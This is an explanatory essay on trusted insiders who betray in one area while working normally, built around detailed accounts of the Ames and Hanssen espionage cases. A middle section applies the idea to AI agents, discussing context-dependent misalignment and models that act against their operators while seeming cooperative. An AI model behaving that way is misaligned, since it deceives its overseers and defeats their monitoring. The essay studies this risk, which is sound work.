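# Trusted insiders who betray in one area while working loyally in others, and what they imply for AI models

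## What does it mean for a trusted insider to betray in only one area?

An intelligence officer can do acceptable work for his service for years while giving a foreign government the names of the service's secret informants. Aldrich Ames did this at the CIA, and Robert Hanssen did it at the FBI. Their employers had given them access to secrets because their jobs required it. Both men kept doing those jobs, so most of what their managers saw day to day was ordinary work.

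Selective betrayal is deliberate harm to one's organisation in one area of conduct by someone who does the rest of the job as expected. This includes outstanding employees as well as mediocre ones whom nobody has reason to dismiss. The term "selective" describes what the person does, whatever they feel. A spy might write a good report because he enjoys the work, or because good reports keep him close to the files he wants to copy, and his manager would read the same report in either case. The harm can be serious even if it is confined to one area, such as the identities of an intelligence service's most valuable informants.

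Security officials and historians of espionage have studied such people for decades. More recently, a few researchers have cited them to argue that an AI model that cooperates almost all the time might still need watching, as an employer watches someone with access to secrets. Both groups use the same terms, most of them official and a few from spy novels.

### Insiders and insider risk

The usual American definitions come from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which President Obama set up in October 2011 under the joint leadership of the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. Its *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) contains Obama's 2011 order and the policy he issued in November 2012. That policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", including buildings, networks, information and other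 staff. It defines the insider threat as the threat that this person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States".

The U.S. Department of Commerce uses almost the same sentence, with "risk" in place of "threat", and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has adapted it for organisations of any kind. Generally, an insider is someone or something with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or people. Insider risk is the chance that the insider uses that access to harm the organisation, deliberately or not.

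The word "unwittingly" makes the official category far wider than spying. It includes a clerk who accidentally sends a classified file to the wrong address. The deliberate acts it covers also differ widely. In *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, the Federation of American Scientists objected that the policy puts three very different sorts of people under one heading.

Selective betrayal is much narrower. It requires deliberate harm, which excludes the clerk, and otherwise normal work, which excludes the man who quits in a rage and wrecks the servers as he leaves. It also excludes lawful whistleblowing. Obama's order forbids agencies from using their insider threat programmes against disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. Unlawful leaks to the press are harder to classify, because the leaker may believe he is serving the country while his agency considers the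 leak harmful.

### The vocabulary of espionage

A source is a person who secretly gives information to an intelligence service. Official reports often call the same person an "asset", which the CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* explains as "a clandestine source; an agent". An agent in this sense is typically a foreigner who spies on his own country for the United States, not a CIA employee. The agency calls its employees officers. Because "AI agent" means something different, "source" is the safer word for the human.

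A mole is an employee of an intelligence service who secretly works for an opposing one. Francis Bacon wrote of "moles" in his 1622 history of Henry VII, and John le Carré made the word popular with his 1974 novel *Tinker, Tailor, Soldier, Spy*. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary Mark Reagan edited for US defence staff, gives this history. Its definitions cover both people planted by the other side and serving employees who change sides but stay in their jobs. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* calls an employee who stays an "agent-in-place", "now working for two employers instead of one", which describes Ames and Hanssen fairly well.

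"Mole" fits Ames and Hanssen better than "double agent," the term people often use for such men, because they were employees of the services they betrayed. In the CIA's usage, a double agent is a source who first works for one intelligence service and then goes to work for a second, most often to spy on the first or feed it false information.

Counterintelligence means finding and stopping spies, including those in one's own service. The official definition in the 2012 policy also includes deceiving and exploiting an opponent's spies, so a service that finds a spy may prefer to leave him in place and feed him false papers rather than arrest him.

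Most of the protection against moles begins with the decision about whom to trust. The US government classifies information that it believes would harm national security if released. Before an employee may see any of it, investigators look into his past, and an official decides whether his access would be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". If the official approves him, he receives a clearance. This judgement about the person does not entitle him to see every secret, because he must also need each one for his work, a rule known as need to know. The rule limits the damage that one cleared person can do, but it is least effective for people whose work gives them a reason to see a great deal, as counterintelligence work often does.

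A reinvestigation is a repeat background check on someone who already holds a clearance. It traditionally took place every ten years for a secret clearance and every five for a top secret one, according to Vergun, in *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. The Defense Department has been moving to continuous vetting, which relies on automated checks of records, and had enrolled about 3.6 million cleared people when Vergun wrote. DCSA, the agency that does the vetting, is replacing the periodic check for cleared contractors' staff with an updated questionnaire every five years, according to its *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance*. This change does not apply to federal civilians, the military or the intelligence agencies, if *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on a job board for people with clearances, is correct.

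Employers reinvestigate trusted insiders because the original decision to trust them can go out of date. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) explains that people change, adversaries adapt, and a risk that nobody could see at hiring may become visible later.

### Bad employees, careless employees and selective betrayers

Three sorts of people who do harm from inside an organisation are easily confused. A generally bad employee is unreliable across the whole job. He misses deadlines, ignores instructions and perhaps cheats on his expenses, and a manager who checks any week of his work will probably find something wrong.

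Other employees do damage without meaning to. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides them into negligent and accidental insiders. Negligent insiders know the rules and ignore them, for instance by letting someone follow them through a secure door or by putting off a security update. Accidental insiders make mistakes, such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. Both can do as much damage as a spy, but the damage happens wherever they happen to be careless, and nobody is choosing what to pass to a buyer. Better training and procedures reduce the damage, though CISA concedes that they cannot prevent every accident.

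A selective betrayer intends harm but confines it to one area. A random week of his work may contain nothing wrong, and he has good reason to keep it that way. Training him in the rules does little, because he already knows them and may use that knowledge to avoid the people who enforce them. CISA's description of intentional insiders as people who act for personal benefit or out of a grievance is too narrow for espionage. Reagan's glossary also lists ideology and loyalty to another country as motives for spying.

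Someone who betrays an employer in one serious way can also be a poor employee in several minor ways. Ames lived far beyond his visible means, and Graves cites a Senate committee's finding that colleagues and investigators missed, mishandled or explained away the warning signs. The minor failings may even help the traitor, if his managers assume they are the whole problem.

### AI agents and misalignment

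An AI model here means a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to produce answers, plans or computer code. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as email or code, with some freedom in how it does a task. For example, a model works as an agent when it reads an inbox, picks out the emails that need a reply and sends the replies, but not when it only suggests the wording of an email.

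An AI model is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers or operators intended. This is close to the definition in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Some misalignment appears in every situation, as it would in a model that flattered every user whatever the question. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in some kinds of situation. It is the closest equivalent in a model to selective betrayal by a person, although the definition doesn't require a motive or anyone paying for the betrayal.

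Whether a model can be an insider depends partly on wording. The American policy of 2012 covers "any person", and Pistillo and colleagues point out that most official frameworks, though not all, are also limited to people. A computer security definition reproduced by the IT Law Wiki uses "entity", which would include a machine. Pistillo and colleagues instead reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can do damage, whether or not anyone intends it. They argue that models in government networks now have this access and that experiments have shown models are capable of such actions. They conclude that the risk from a model is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk a human insider poses. They count a model's honest mistakes as part of that risk, as the official definition does with human mistakes.

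Graves applies counterintelligence more narrowly, only where a system has trusted access, some discretion and enough influence to shape what an institution believes, while its own workings remain hard to inspect. She treats an invented fact as an accuracy problem, failure on a standard test as a performance problem, and a software flaw that lets outsiders reach the model as a cybersecurity problem. She thinks models can come to occupy an "insider-like position", though she does not think they are spies, moles or double agents.

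These two accounts differ more than they seem to. The definition of insider risk that Pistillo and colleagues adopt includes an AI agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake, though the closest human equivalent is an employee who mistypes an address. Selective betrayal requires deliberate harm, and there is no settled view of what would count as deliberate in a model. Pursuing a goal its operators did not set may be enough, or the model may also have to conceal what it is doing. Whether a model can be usefully compared with a mole depends largely on which standard is used.

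### The argument in four premises

The argument that connects the spies with the machines runs as follows.

1. People can be reliable in most of what they do and still betray in one area.
2. Their ordinary conduct does not reveal it.
3. An AI model could be like this.
4. So good general behaviour is not enough to rule an AI model out as an adversary.

Premise 1 is that some trusted insiders betray in one area while working loyally in others. One well-documented case would be enough to establish it. Possible cases include Ames, Hanssen, and Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba while her employer thought her outstanding. Why these people spied and how they lived with both roles are also relevant to the premise, because the answers affect whether their loyal work was ever really separate from the betrayal.

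Premise 2 is less clear. "Does not reveal" might mean that the ordinary conduct held no sign at all, or only signs too weak or too common for anyone to act on. The difference matters in practice because the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) tells agencies that their programmes should detect anomalous behaviour and should not target individuals. Such a programme can only work if the betrayal produces an anomaly that somebody can see. Three famous spies are too few to show how often it does. Studies of many insider cases are a better test, together with a calculation of how much a good record should raise an employer's confidence in someone.

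Premise 3 is about what is possible, and it does not follow from premises 1 and 2. A model has no career, family or debts, and developers can copy it and test it in ways no employer could test an officer. The spy cases may make the idea easier to grasp, but the evidence has to come from experiments and incidents in which usually cooperative models acted against their operators.

Premise 4 is also the conclusion, and it is easy to overstate. Someone can accept it and still believe that a particular model is very probably harmless, partly because it has behaved well. The dispute is then about what an operator should do about the remaining doubt. This practical question motivates the proposal to treat mostly cooperative models as potential insiders, and the answer depends on how much of what is true of Ames, Hanssen and Montes is also true of AI models.

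## How did Aldrich Ames spy for nine years while working at the CIA?

FBI agents arrested Aldrich Ames near his house in Arlington, Virginia, on 21 February 1994. He was 52, had worked for the CIA for 31 years, and had been selling its secrets to Moscow for almost nine of them. The fullest public account of how he did it is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994). The committee's staff relied heavily on a classified investigation by the CIA Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. A public abstract gives that investigation's main findings. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) covers the FBI's share of the failure. The three accounts agree on the main facts, and they describe a man who was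 far from a model employee.

### His two careers

Ames's father worked for the CIA, and Ames had summer jobs there as a teenager before he joined full-time in 1962 as a clerk. Five years later he began training as an operations officer, someone who recruits and manages sources. A psychological assessment put him near the low end for the qualities the work required, because he seemed to be a loner who would struggle to win over strangers. His trainers still rated him "strong".

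From 1985, Ames also worked for the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, and after 1991 for its Russian successor. The table covers both careers, using postings and ratings from the Senate committee and the CIA Inspector General.

| Years | Work for the CIA | How the CIA rated him | Work for the KGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–67 | Clerk handling documents | Good | None known |
| 1969–72 | Ankara | "Strong" at first, unsuited to field work by the end | None known |
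| 1972–76 | Headquarters, Soviet and East European Division | Mostly "strong" | None known |
| 1976–81 | New York, handling two important Soviet sources | Highest of his career; top 10% of his grade in early 1982 | None known |
| 1981–83 | Mexico City | Increasingly weak | None known |
| 1983–85 | Headquarters, counterintelligence branch chief for Soviet operations | "Excellent" from his supervisor; near the lower quarter of his grade | First approach in April 1985, $50,000 in May, main handover on 13 June |
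| 1985–86 | Italian language training | No rating given | Regular meetings and cash in Washington |
| 1986–89 | Rome, branch chief | Mediocre to poor | Bags of documents; over $1.8 million received by May 1989 |
| 1989–90 | Headquarters, two East and West European branches | Third from bottom of 200 officers | Hidden exchange sites in Washington, meetings abroad |
| 1990–91 | Counterintelligence Center, then a working group on the KGB | Known to managers as a poor performer | Data on American double-agent operations |
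| 1991–94 | Counternarcotics Center | "Strong" from supervisors; bottom sixth of his grade | Meetings in Caracas and Bogotá, until his arrest |

Ames did his best work in New York, when he was still loyal, as far as anyone knows. His appraisals there won him his last promotion, in May 1982, and the officer who had supervised him recommended him for the counterintelligence post in 1983. His supervisors in Mexico City, however, had recently advised against giving him another job in Latin America because of his drinking, his missing accounts and his generally poor work. They raised no objection when headquarters asked for him, and his new managers did not learn of the problems.

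Ames's written appraisals were also too generous. Between 1983 and 1985 his supervisor called his performance excellent, but he ranked near the lower quarter of officers of his grade. The same thing happened at the Counternarcotics Center. The rankings are probably more accurate, because a supervisor can praise one officer in writing without marking down another, whereas a ranking has to put somebody at the bottom.

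Still, some of his work was good. The Inspector General credited him with analytical and writing skills, and with successfully managing relations with American military intelligence units in Italy. In August and September 1985, he was one of three officers who questioned Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel who had just defected. The CIA considered Yurchenko one of its most important defectors ever. Ames took part in 20 sessions while telling the KGB everything Yurchenko revealed.

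### The meetings his employer had approved

At first, Ames met Soviet officials as part of his CIA work, so he did not need to arrange secret meetings. In March 1984, in addition to his branch job, he began helping a CIA field office look for possible sources among Soviet officials in Washington. His immediate supervisor, the field office and the FBI all approved. One of the officials he met was Sergey Chuvakhin, an arms control specialist at the Soviet embassy.

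On 16 April 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy and asked for Chuvakhin. Chuvakhin expected a talk about security policy, and the CIA expected Ames to assess him as a possible source. Ames handed the duty officer an envelope for the senior KGB man in the building. It contained a note about two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA, a page from a staff directory with his name highlighted, and a request for $50,000. Ames considered the note almost worthless because the CIA believed the KGB controlled these volunteers. By his own account, he planned a single swindle to clear his debts. The KGB agreed to his price on 15 May, and Chuvakhin gave him the cash two days later.

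Ames then regularly passed information to Chuvakhin over lunch and usually came away with between $20,000 and $50,000. Anyone who saw the two men together had an innocent explanation for the meeting. The FBI later identified more than 14 of these meetings between May 1985 and July 1986. CIA officials told the Senate committee that Ames wanted his superiors to see Chuvakhin as worth pursuing, but not so promising that a colleague might take over the operation.

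By July 1985 Ames had stopped filing the written reports on his meetings that the FBI and CIA required. The FBI asked the CIA for them two or three times and then gave up. The field office knew the reports were missing but did not tell his managers in the Soviet division. Senior people there later said they had not known about the meetings and would have forbidden them for someone in his position.

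Ames told the CIA Inspector General's investigators that he held the reports back on purpose, because full reports might have contained contradictions or persuaded his superiors that Chuvakhin was a waste of time. But he had been late with paperwork since his New York days, well before he had anything to hide. His laziness gave him cover that a conscientious officer would not have had, because the FBI presumed he was being slow again.

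He used the same arrangement in Rome, where his colleagues assumed he was cultivating a Soviet embassy official named Aleksey Khrenkov. A subordinate became suspicious and searched the office database. She concluded that he was not reporting all his contacts, but she did not tell any senior manager.

### Why one handover did most of the damage

On 13 June 1985 Ames met Chuvakhin again and gave him copies of documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources reporting on the Soviet Union. He had carried the five to seven pounds of documents out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags. The KGB had not asked for them or promised him more money. CIA officials testified that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive material to the KGB at a single meeting.

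Ames could do so much in an afternoon because of his job. As a counterintelligence branch chief, he reviewed whether sources were genuine and whether the other side had discovered them, which required knowing who they were. Under need to know, he could therefore see nearly all of the CIA's Soviet cases. A list of a dozen names is also short, and the CIA could not make the names secret again once he had handed them over. He also had a reason to name sources inside the KGB early, since they might hear about him and warn the CIA.

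The CIA learned of the arrests slowly. In September 1985 it learned that the Soviets had arrested a source in Moscow, and over the next four months that they had arrested two more, who had been posted to European countries. The Soviets later executed all three. In January 1987 the CIA division's head of Soviet counterintelligence wrote that he knew of no remaining Soviet case "that is producing anything worthwhile".

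Counts of the losses differ because they measure different things. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that the Soviets learned about over 20 operations in this period. It also wrote that as many as 30 CIA and FBI operations had run into trouble or been uncovered by the Soviets in 1985 and 1986. Ames was not responsible for all of them. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General attributed the execution of at least ten sources to information he provided.

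Ames's later spying was also serious. He admitted giving the KGB information on more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases over the nine years. But the losses of 1985 and 1986 resulted from what he handed over in the first weeks, and after January 1986 the division let far fewer people know about its new cases. Catching him in 1987 would have prevented several more years of spying, but it would not have saved most of the people he had already named.

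In late 1985 the KGB promised Ames $2 million on top of his regular payments. By May 1989 it had paid him over $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 for him, and he may have received about $2.5 million in total. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he took home $336,164 in salary from the CIA and spent at least $1,397,300.

### What his colleagues knew

Many people at the CIA knew about some of Ames's failings, especially his drinking. Security officers had to help him home from a Christmas party in 1973 and found him drunk again at the next year's. They put notes in his security file but apparently did not tell his supervisors. His supervisors in Mexico City did know, and one recommended that he get counselling for alcohol when he got home. He had one session, and the medical office did not ask anyone else how much he drank. One supervisor in Rome recalled that he was drunk about three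 times a week. After an embassy reception there in 1987, he passed out in the street and woke in hospital. His boss gave him an oral warning and later extended his tour by a year.

His security lapses went back just as far. In 1976 he left a briefcase of papers about a Soviet source on a New York subway train. The FBI recovered it within hours, and his superiors told him off. In 1984 he brought Rosario Casas, the Colombian woman he later married, to housing where undercover officers were staying, and one of them complained. The next summer he took her to the safe house where the CIA was questioning Yurchenko. The head of the Soviet division was upset but took no official action. The CIA Inspector General found that Ames received one official security violation in his career, for leaving his office safe open on 2 July 1985, less than three weeks after he had given the KGB the names.

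Almost all of Ames's managers knew that he filed his financial accounts late, and several complained about it in his appraisals. The accounts also had a security purpose, because managers could use them to check how an officer spent his time and money. In Rome, Ames became so tired of the complaints that he closed his official account and paid expenses with his own money.

Ames's spending began to attract attention in Rome. Colleagues talked about his trips around Europe, and one knew that the couple's telephone bills came to $5,000 a month. The security officer raised his spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer in Rome. But Ames had told people that Rosario came from a rich family, and this seemed to settle the matter. After returning in 1989, he paid $540,000 in cash for the house in Arlington and bought a Jaguar with a $25,000 loan from his credit union. He traded it in for a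 new one in January 1992. Investigators were looking into his finances by then, but they did not notice the second car until much later.

Ames's ordinary conduct therefore did show problems, but some were much more informative than others. The drinking and the late accounts went back years before 1985, and managers told the Inspector General that other officers drank more. Such habits might justify moving someone to a less sensitive job, but they could not distinguish a spy from a bad employee. The unreported meetings and the unexplained money pointed far more specifically to spying, but far fewer people knew about them. Ames's case does support the claim that someone can do acceptable work for an employer he is betraying, though calling him "reliable in most of what he did" would be generous.

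### Why nobody put the signs together

No single manager knew Ames's full record. Supervisors talked to him about his lapses or ignored them, then passed him on to the next office without a written warning. In February 1985, two months before he went to the Soviet embassy, the counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive post because he planned to marry a foreigner. The head of the operations directorate, which runs the CIA's sources, accepted the advice, but Ames stayed in his post.

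Officers in the directorate also found it hard to believe that one of them could be a spy. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence described a "corporate elite" who treated anyone with the right training and an overseas tour as a member of a club. Their disbelief was partly a reaction to James Angleton, head of the counterintelligence staff until 1974, who had been convinced that the KGB had a mole in the agency. The agency had dismissed several officers on his suspicions without good reason, which discredited mole hunting. The CIA Inspector General accepted that mole hunting had not recovered, but thought that people were also using Angleton as an excuse to neglect it.

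A second traitor made the problem harder. The CIA had hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and told him about several Moscow sources to prepare him for a posting there. It dismissed him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph (lie detector) test. He is believed to have met the KGB in January 1985. Yurchenko's information exposed him that August, during questioning that Ames helped conduct. In September, Howard escaped FBI surveillance and fled abroad.

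Howard was a good explanation for the first losses, and probably the right one for some of them. On 13 June, the day Ames handed over his documents, the KGB blocked a meeting in the Soviet Union between a CIA officer and a source. Investigators now presume that Howard had given that man away, although Ames named him as well. But by the end of 1985 the Soviet division had established that Howard had known nothing of the three men whose arrests came to light that autumn and winter. When the CIA counted 16 lost sources in 1988, it was sure that Howard had known about three and thought that he might have known about seven more, which left six losses that must have had another cause.

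A presidential advisory board that examined the Howard case in 1986 warned that nobody in the Soviet division could "think the unthinkable", namely that a serving officer might be a spy. William Casey, the CIA's director, wrote an angry memorandum about it to the head of operations. The Senate committee found little sign that this affected the search for the cause of the losses.

Investigators also considered whether the KGB was reading the CIA's communications, or whether each source had been caught through his own mistake. In 1987 they spent months on the theory that Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, had let the KGB into the embassy in Moscow, before deciding that he had not. The KGB added to the confusion by feeding the CIA false explanations and making arrested sources appear to be free.

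Even the speed of the arrests misled the CIA's specialists. They reasonably but wrongly assumed that the KGB would never arrest so many sources at once if it had someone inside the agency to protect. Ames's handlers told him that they regretted the danger the arrests had put him in, but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

The CIA also investigated the wrong people. In 1988 it looked into another employee of the Soviet division, who had known about some of the lost cases, had trouble with polygraph examinations, and spent far more than his salary. The extra money came from a spouse's inheritance. This inquiry occupied the only investigator on the case for a year, and it must have made it easier to believe that Ames's money came from his wife's rich Colombian family. In a separate inquiry, an investigator reviewed 90 employees of one office and found ten suspects,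 but reported that there were so many "problem personalities" that none stood out.

### How the investigators found him

In October 1986 the CIA set up a team of four, two of them retired officers, to study the losses. The FBI formed its own group of six that month because it had lost two sources. Both teams mostly analysed the files of the lost cases. Neither made a full list of the CIA employees who had known about those cases and then examined each person on it. The FBI's group disbanded after September 1987, and the CIA's search had almost stopped by the end of 1988.

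The first direct tip came in November 1989, when a colleague who knew the Ames family well told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames was living beyond his means. The colleague also knew that Rosario's family was not rich and that Ames had had access to the lost cases. The lone investigator soon found that Ames had no mortgage on his house and had made three large cash transactions. He then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over his work. When he returned, his superiors gave him leads they considered more urgent.

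In December 1990 he asked the agency's Office of Security to reinvestigate Ames. The check was thorough. One co-worker said he would not be surprised if Ames were a spy, then took the remark back because Ames did not fit the profile. The security officer who reviewed the results saw no counterintelligence problem. Ames also passed a polygraph in April 1991, as he had in 1986. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very little information, that Rosario's family was prominent and well off. By autumn the investigators had put the inquiry into Ames on hold.

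In the spring of 1991, just as this effort failed, two CIA officers separately decided to revive the search, and two FBI employees joined them. By August they had a list of 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases, and they picked 29 for closer attention. Every member of the team put Ames on the list, although some suspected others more. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General gives a more telling figure, that only about forty CIA employees had had access to all the lost cases.

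Ames's finances set him apart from the other suspects. In June 1992 the CIA investigator wrote to Ames's banks and credit card companies and learned that Ames and Rosario were charging up to $30,000 a month. That August another member of the team compared the dates of Ames's cash deposits with those of his meetings with Chuvakhin in 1985 and 1986, and found that he had usually deposited the money on the next business day after a meeting. In October the team traced most of the large transfers to an account in Zurich.

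According to the public record, reports from human sources helped much less. From 1987 the CIA and FBI tried to recruit Soviet intelligence officers who might know what had gone wrong, but the Senate committee called the results "relatively marginal". Other reports hurt the investigation. In 1990 a defector described a mole recruited in the 1970s, and investigators spent more than a year on the lead before judging it unreliable. In October 1991 a CIA officer abroad reported a story about another mole, which he had probably made up. But the published accounts leave out classified information, so a source may have helped more than they show.

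The team's final report, in March 1993, concluded that there had been a mole and listed about forty people with access, including Ames. The FBI then opened a full investigation, tapped his telephone and searched his rubbish, where in September agents found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá. They arrested him the following February because he was about to leave for Moscow on CIA business. He pleaded guilty in April 1994 and received a life sentence.

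The search took longer than necessary. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General pointed out that investigators could have drawn up the list of forty names years earlier. It also noted that the bank records that matched Ames's meetings existed by 1987 or 1988, though nobody asked for them until the summer of 1992.

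## How did Robert Hanssen spy from inside FBI counterintelligence?

After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI believed there was another mole, possibly a more damaging one, and spent years looking for him in the CIA. The mole was Robert Hanssen, one of the FBI's own counterintelligence agents. He first sold secrets to Moscow in 1979 and was still selling them when his colleagues arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

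Two public accounts cover most of the case. One is the unclassified summary of the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), which draws on more than 200 interviews, including long ones with Hanssen. The other is *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, in which Pluta, the FBI agent who ran the case, drew partly on the KGB's own files to describe Hanssen's dealings with the agency from 1985 onwards.

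### Desk jobs with a wide view

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976, aged 31, after dental school, business school, accountancy and a few years in the Chicago police. He showed little talent for operational work but was unusually good with computers. In New York in 1979 he helped set up the office's counterintelligence database, which put him at the centre of its flow of information. Before he moved to counterintelligence, he had spent hours in the closed-file room reading Soviet espionage cases that had nothing to do with his job. From those files he worked out who some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources were.

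His later posts at headquarters sounded dull but gave him access to a great deal of information. The Budget Unit had to justify the FBI's spending to Congress, so he saw papers from every part of the Intelligence Division. The Soviet Analytical Unit knew about the FBI's most sensitive human sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union. He returned to that unit in 1987 and later told investigators that this access had made the post "overwhelmingly attractive."

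| Dates | Post | Spying | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1976 – Oct 1979 | Gary, Indiana, then New York | None known | – |
| Nov 1979 – spring 1981 | New York counterintelligence, then Budget Unit | For the GRU, Soviet military intelligence | At least $21,000 |
| Spring 1981 – Sept 1985 | Budget Unit, then Soviet Analytical Unit | None known | – |
| Oct 1985 – Dec 1991 | New York squad supervisor; Soviet Analytical Unit; inspections; Soviet Section | For the KGB | At least $500,000 and three diamonds |
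| Dec 1991 – July 1999 | Unit chief for economic espionage; Washington field office; State Department | One failed approach to the GRU, July 1993 | None |
| July 1999 – Feb 2001 | State Department; headquarters for the last five weeks | For the KGB's Russian successor | $50,000, and another $50,000 that the FBI found first |

### Three periods of spying and two long gaps

In November 1979, eight months after he joined the counterintelligence squad, Hanssen delivered a package during working hours to a GRU officer at a Soviet trade organisation. He told the GRU that he was an FBI agent but did not give his name. His most serious disclosure in this period was the identity of a long-standing FBI source inside the GRU.

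Hanssen stopped spying in the spring of 1981, when his wife found him in their basement reading a message from the GRU. By his own account, he confessed to a priest, who told him he didn't have to turn himself in but suggested that he give the money to charity. He then passed no information for about four and a half years, although he saw far more in his new jobs at headquarters than he had in New York.

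In October 1985, just after moving back to New York, Hanssen wrote anonymously to the KGB in Washington and asked for $100,000. His letter named three KGB officers who were working for the United States: Sergey Motorin, Valeriy Martynov and Boris Yuzhin. The Soviets executed Motorin and Martynov and imprisoned Yuzhin. Pluta concluded that Hanssen named them to protect himself, as Ames had done with his own list. Ames had already given the KGB all three names in June, so Hanssen's letter confirmed what the KGB had heard, and nobody can say how much the letter itself contributed to their punishment.

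Hanssen caused other losses on his own. On 28 April 1989 the FBI opened a secret investigation of Felix Bloch, a senior State Department official whom it suspected of spying. Hanssen told the KGB about it on 22 May. Early in June, Bloch's Soviet contact suddenly left for Moscow, and on 22 June a caller warned Bloch that "a contagious disease is suspected". The FBI questioned Bloch that day and the next, but never managed to take the case further. Hanssen also handed over American plans for nuclear war, the locations of KGB defectors, budget papers covering the whole counterintelligence programme, and an FBI review of past allegations that the Soviets had moles in American intelligence. In all, Pluta counted more than 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks.

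In December 1991 Hanssen collected $12,000 and broke off contact again. He told investigators that he had felt increasingly guilty and had confessed to priests. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General doubted this, because his risk of exposure was rising at the time. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and the FBI and CIA had just begun a new joint search for moles, which Hanssen knew about.

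Hanssen next approached the Russians in July 1993. He walked up to a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building, introduced himself as an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and offered him a package about double agents. The officer refused it. The Russians assumed that the Americans had staged the approach and protested to the US government. The FBI investigated but failed to identify Hanssen, who followed the case on the bureau's computer system.

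He did not spy again until 1999, when he was heavily in debt and discovered that the FBI was hunting a mole. The Russians paid him $50,000 that August but then repeatedly failed to collect the packages he left, so he mailed them a disk. His last successful exchange was in November 2000.

Hanssen was arrested a little over 21 years after he delivered his first package. For about 12 of those years he passed nothing, as far as anyone knows. His only reinvestigation was in 1996, in the middle of his longest break. Even a thorough check of his movements that year might have found no contact with the Russians, although it could still have turned up money from his earlier spying.

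### On how many working days did he pass secrets?

After his first letters to the KGB, Hanssen mostly used dead drops, hidden places where one person leaves a package for another to collect. The first was under a footbridge in a Virginia park. Hanssen put a vertical strip of white tape on a nearby signpost when he was ready. The KGB left its package in a rubbish bag under the bridge and added a horizontal strip, and Hanssen added another vertical strip after collecting it. In later exchanges, each side left something for the other on the same evening. He also added six to every month, day and hour in his messages, so that anyone else who read one would turn up at the wrong time.

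Hanssen refused to meet KGB officers and never told them his name. In 1988 he wrote that he had to arrange his flights and excuses while "not leaving a pattern of absence or travel". The worry was sensible, since matching dates later helped investigators expose Ames.

Pluta's count of the exchanges allows a rough estimate of how rare they were. Hanssen served from 12 January 1976 to 18 February 2001, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Indictment* (2001). That period contains 6,550 weekdays, or roughly 5,800 working days after subtracting 30 days a year for holidays and leave. Pluta described 22 packages and 27 letters from Hanssen to the Russians, and 33 packages from them to him.

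- Packages from Hanssen only: 22 ÷ 5,800 = 0.4% of working days
- Packages and letters from Hanssen: 49 ÷ 5,800 = 0.8%
- Everything in both directions: 82 ÷ 5,800 = 1.4%

The middle figure is probably the most useful, though it is approximate because some letters travelled inside packages, some exchanges took place at weekends, and the affidavit leaves out his work for the GRU. Doubling the number of packages and letters to allow for missing ones would raise the share of his working days only to 1.7%. Even if all 49 packages and letters had fallen in his busiest years, between October 1985 and December 1991, they would have taken up about 3.4% of his working days in that period.

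A manager who picked 20 days of Hanssen's career at random to watch him would have had about a one in six chance of including a day when he sent the Russians something. To see him do it, the manager would also have had to follow him to a postbox or a footbridge after dark.

Handing over secrets was only a small part of Hanssen's spying. He also had to find documents, copy them and take them out of the building. He built encryption devices and counted his cash while on duty, and he made thousands of improper computer searches in his last years as a spy. The FBI would therefore have had a far better chance of catching him by checking what he read than by waiting to see him deliver it.

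### What his colleagues saw

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General called Hanssen a "mediocre agent", but his appraisals were average to favourable, and he stayed on the path to promotion for much of his career. Early supervisors thought him clever and analytical, and in 2003 the FBI was still using a system he had devised for deciding which cases to handle first. When he devised it, he was already selling secrets to the GRU or would soon start.

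Hanssen was much worse at managing people. The squad he supervised in New York from 1985 largely ran itself, which hid the problem. At the Soviet Analytical Unit he received very favourable appraisals, though he produced little and his supervisor considered him the "strangest person" he had worked with at the FBI. As chief of the economic espionage unit from 1992, he sat in his office for hours listening to language tapes and turned down an unusually high share of the investigations that field offices proposed. The FBI removed him from that post in 1994.

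His superiors then moved him to an out-of-the-way job as the FBI's representative at a State Department office that deals with foreign embassies. The work took a few hours a day. Neither agency supervised him, and in six years nobody wrote an appraisal of his work. He watched films on his laptop and visited friends. He also had a desktop computer linked to Automated Case Support, the system that held the FBI's case files.

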